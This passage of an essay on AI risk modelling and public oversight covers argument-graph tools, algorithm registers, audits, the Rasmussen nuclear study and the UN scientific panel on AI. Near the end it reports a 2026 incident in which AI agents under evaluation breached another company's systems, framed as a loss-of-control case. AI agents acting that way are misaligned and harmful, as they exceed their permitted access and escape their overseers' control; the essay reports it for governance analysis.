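AMTAIR's developer argues that badly designed interfaces and people who restrict access to models, rather than graphs and equations themselves, exclude those without technical training. In this view, experts who call a disaster "highly likely" are already reasoning about probability, and a graph only makes that reasoning visible. Users can start with a coloured diagram and go on to the probability tables if they want more detail. Each number stays linked to the original wording, and anyone can change an assumption and see how the result changes.

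The first part of this reply is convincing. A writer can claim in prose that weak regulation makes disaster likely without saying how likely, or how one leads to the other. Anyone who draws the same claim as a graph has to choose an arrow and a number, and a critic can dispute both. The published extract of AMTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument contains an arithmetic error that readers can find because the numbers are there.

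But a graph shows only the assumptions it contains. Nothing on the screen marks a missing variable, so a newcomer will probably not notice that it is missing. It can also be hard to tell where a number came from. In AMTAIR's graph of Carlsmith's argument, a probability that a language model supplied can look just like one that Carlsmith chose.

There is little evidence about users. AMTAIR's developer reports no trial in which members of the public used the system to question a policy, and leaves it to future work to test whether such graphs improve group reasoning. Earlier experience with MTAIR's software and with finished computer simulations is not encouraging either.

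Researchers could easily test whether an interactive graph helps people find flaws in a policy argument. They could give one group of volunteers the argument in prose and another group the same argument as a graph, with one wrong number and one important cause missing in both versions. If the graph helped people find the wrong number but not the missing cause, designers would know that they still needed to make omissions easier to notice.

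Users have limited power if they can change only the probabilities, however good the interface is. In the earlier graph with only a takeover path, a user can set every slider anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the model will still show no benefit from a policy against gradual disempowerment, because whoever chose the variables left that risk out. The user's changes also appear only on the user's own screen, while the minister still sees the official version.

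AMTAIR builds graphs from written arguments, so it could offer something better than sliders. A trade union could enter its own report on AI and jobs, get a rival graph, and ask the government to explain where the two differ. This may be the system's best democratic use, because the union would choose the variables as well as the numbers.

AMTAIR would not work equally well for everyone, though. Its developer expects it to handle academic papers more easily than less structured writing, and warns that it may give too much weight to writers who sound like authorities. A benefit claimant's angry letter could describe a cause that appears in no academic paper, and the software might well extract it badly or not at all. Someone would have to help the claimant put the argument into a form the software can read, and then check the result with them.

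### Who reads an algorithm register?

Several European cities already publish information about software that affects their residents. Rotterdam, for example, has an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses, with notes on their purpose and risks. In May 2024 the city's Court of Auditors published *Kleur bekennen* ("Show your colours"), its second investigation of how the city uses algorithms. According to de Troya and colleagues, the auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the register was supposed to inform.

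The register was also incomplete. The auditors identified more than 60 algorithms that might carry risks, some of them very advanced, according to *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*, an article in the Dutch local-government publication Gemeente.nu. In mid-September the register listed 20 algorithms, eight of them in the high-risk category, so a resident who read every entry would still have missed most of those the auditors had identified.

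The auditors' main criticism was that the city had left officials to decide which ethical risks to accept, although this requires political choices. Their director, Marjolein van Asselt, told the council that politicians had to set the framework. It was also unclear how officials arrived at their risk assessments, and the city had not yet kept a promise to involve residents in developing algorithms.

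In 2021 the same auditors had already found that a tool for detecting benefit fraud could discriminate by ethnicity. It was trained only on data from claimants the city had chosen to re-examine, when data on all claimants would have been fairer. The city switched the tool off.

A 2023 study by the Dutch national Algoritmeregister divided the register's users into nine groups, including citizens and the public bodies that supply the entries. A single page is unlikely to serve all of them. De Troya and colleagues report that auditors and researchers have found that registers either contain too little information to be useful or are too technical for citizens, and that some critics would prefer registers designed for watchdogs and oversight authorities.

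Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, used the national register, public documents and news reports to study how the ten largest municipalities use algorithms. It then had to file freedom of information requests for the impact assessments, and all but two municipalities missed the legal deadline for replying. Few individual residents would have persisted that long. The group concluded that public information about the use of algorithms fell short.

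Writing the entries can also help officials, because they have to find out what software they run and what could go wrong with it. This improves management even if no citizen visits the page, but it doesn't give the public a say.

Politicians may be poorly informed too. *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (Gemeente Utrecht, 2025), a summary of a similar audit, reports that Utrecht's city council learns about algorithms only in outline and that officials often fail to follow up on risks. It recommends a better register and a clearer distinction between small algorithms and those with a large impact.

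The Rotterdam audit led the council to ask for a plan, and by April 2025 there was a draft political framework of values for algorithms, according to the city government's background paper for a council proposal (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). The auditors had the authority to investigate and the council could demand an answer, but a resident reading the register had no authority to do either.

The publisher of an AI risk model should decide who each part of the disclosure is for. Most people need a page on which harms the model counts and what would change its recommendations. Auditors, journalists and campaign groups need the full structure and the source of every number. They can then alert people who would never open the file themselves, as long as some public body has to respond.

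### What 22 experts wanted from audits and disclosure

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop on AI risk modelling. The 22 participants were specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and AI governance. Several of their ideas concern who should build and check the models.

Some participants thought AI developers should have to produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators would then test, challenge or extend with their own information. Participants also warned against letting an organisation sell services to a developer and later audit that developer's model. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning auditors at random. Random assignment makes sense because an auditor that the developer picks has a reason to be lenient if it wants more work.

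The participants favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. For example, a model might show that most ransomware groups fail at one step, and that a certain AI system doubles their chance of getting past it. This information could help a hospital improve its defences, but it could also help a ransomware group.

Tiered disclosure has a democratic drawback, because the general public gets the least detail. A company could also claim that information is dangerous when it is only embarrassing. But criminals gain nothing from learning which harms a team left out, who paid for the model or how the team combined its experts' answers. A team should publish all of that and give a reason for anything else it withholds. An independent auditor who has seen the withheld items could then check that the reasons are genuine.

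Companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. Workshop participants discussed legal protection for people who report a danger in good faith before anyone has fixed it. They cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral third party because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. Such protection needs limits, or a company could escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it.

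The participants broadly expected the field to need several models. A model that tests whether AI has crossed a threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard works best. Comparing models with different structures also helps show which results depend on a particular assumption. One model might estimate annual damage at $1 billion and another at $10 billion, yet both might show that better email filters reduce damage more than staff training does. A minister could then choose the filters without knowing which estimate was right.

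Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the teams that built them think alike. If every team counts damage in dollars, their models could all rank the policies in the same order and overlook lost privacy. At least one of the models should come from people with a different outlook, as the Bariloche model did in the 1970s.

Participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to revise a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. The list would also help outsiders, because a critic who disproved an assumption could point to the results that depend on it.

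Workshop attendees saw a trade-off between participation and effectiveness. A process open to many people may have more legitimacy, but it can make agreement harder and give interest groups more chances to apply pressure. A small specialist body can act faster, but may struggle to win trust or get the information it needs. Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing the arrangement to suit the decision.

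That is sensible, though specialists may overestimate the trade-off. None of the participants' listed fields represents the people who would bear the harm, and those people might give effectiveness less weight. Participation also takes less time when it concerns choices that rarely change. Every few years, a public panel could decide which harms a model must report, while specialists revised the probabilities every month.

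### How a famous nuclear risk study lost its endorsement

The nuclear industry has already had a dispute over who checks an official risk model. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead a study of reactor accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded it as regulator, published the final version in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

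Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two methods that modellers still rely on. A fault tree works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with a first failure and follows what the safety systems and operators do next.

Few people read the whole study, but many read its executive summary. The summary gave the chance of an accident at 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people as about one in a million a year, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. Critics attacked the figures, and Congressman Morris Udall pressed the regulator for a review. The regulator appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978.

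Lewis's group thought the method was an important advance and wanted the regulator to use it more. But it found that the study greatly understated its margins of error and was very hard for outsiders to follow. It also said the executive summary described the study poorly. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low.

In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Its account of how accidents happen was therefore more useful than its overall risk estimate, which had received most of the attention.

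The review came three years after publication, when the meteorite comparison had already influenced public debate. An AI risk model could be obsolete by then, so auditors would have to review it before a government relies on it. They should also check the summary and the press release as carefully as the calculations, because most politicians and journalists will read those instead.

The reviewers in 1978 were also specialists, and no public panel took part. But they were independent of the team that built the model, and an elected politician had helped bring about the review. This arrangement was enough to correct an official claim, but it did not let the public say how much nuclear risk it would accept.

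### A climate panel for AI

Participants in the 2026 workshop saw the appeal of an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC has no official climate model. Independent groups build the models, and the IPCC compares their published results. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later.

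The same procedure lets a government weaken a finding it dislikes. Jackson and colleagues write that the IPCC's need for consensus has made it vulnerable to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. An AI panel would face similar pressure from companies and governments that want their systems to look safe.

Copying the IPCC would create two further problems. Its full assessments take more than five years, and most of the evidence on AI would be out of date by then. The companies that make the most advanced AI systems also hold much of the evidence about them, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures without an oil company's permission.

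The UN now has a panel that avoids some of these problems. According to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and voted to appoint its 40 members in February 2026. They serve until February 2029. Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts* reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants and are expected to act independently of governments and companies.

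The co-chairs of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's *Panel Members* describes members from all five UN regions, with backgrounds in universities, companies, civil society, government and technical work. Two members work for Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). These two bring useful knowledge, but they should not help judge their employers' systems.

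The panel is more international than most groups of AI experts. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists members from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, and the Microsoft researcher is Ethiopian, so at least 5 of the 40 members are African. In the Delphi study, only 2 of the 211 experts who gave a region were African. One panel member comes from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. This spread makes the panel less likely to overlook a whole region's concerns, but its members are still experts whom no public has elected.

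The UN panel produces an annual scientific report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. According to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. This limited mandate suits a body of experts because it leaves decisions about acceptable risk to governments.

The panel has worked much faster than the IPCC. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covers, including the economy, security, human rights and democracy, and child safety. A risk model that covered all seven would need far more than one outcome variable.

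On 21 September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about a summer incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI: it has a misaligned goal, it can act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. All three were present in this incident. The incident was stopped, but the panel found that this does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents.

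The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen later. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is close to what the 2020 manifesto calls on modellers to do. Modellers can also turn the three conditions into variables and argue about the probabilities separately.

Even this panel makes choices that outsiders may dispute. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the definition of AI in the preliminary report because it leaves out the people who design and train AI systems, continuing a trend in official definitions since 2019. Salvaggio fears that policies which use the definition will leave them out too. Elsewhere in the report, the panel does state that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. But a modeller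 who started from the definition alone could easily draw a graph with no variable for companies' decisions. The panel could publish the definitions it rejected, with its reasons, just as a modelling team should publish the model structures it rejected.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that bodies like the UN's AI panel need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority when they fail to balance the two. The panel could strengthen both by comparing rival risk models in public and reporting where its own members disagree. It would have more trouble checking the confidential parts of a company's model, because it cannot enforce standards and will probably see those parts only if the company agrees to show them.
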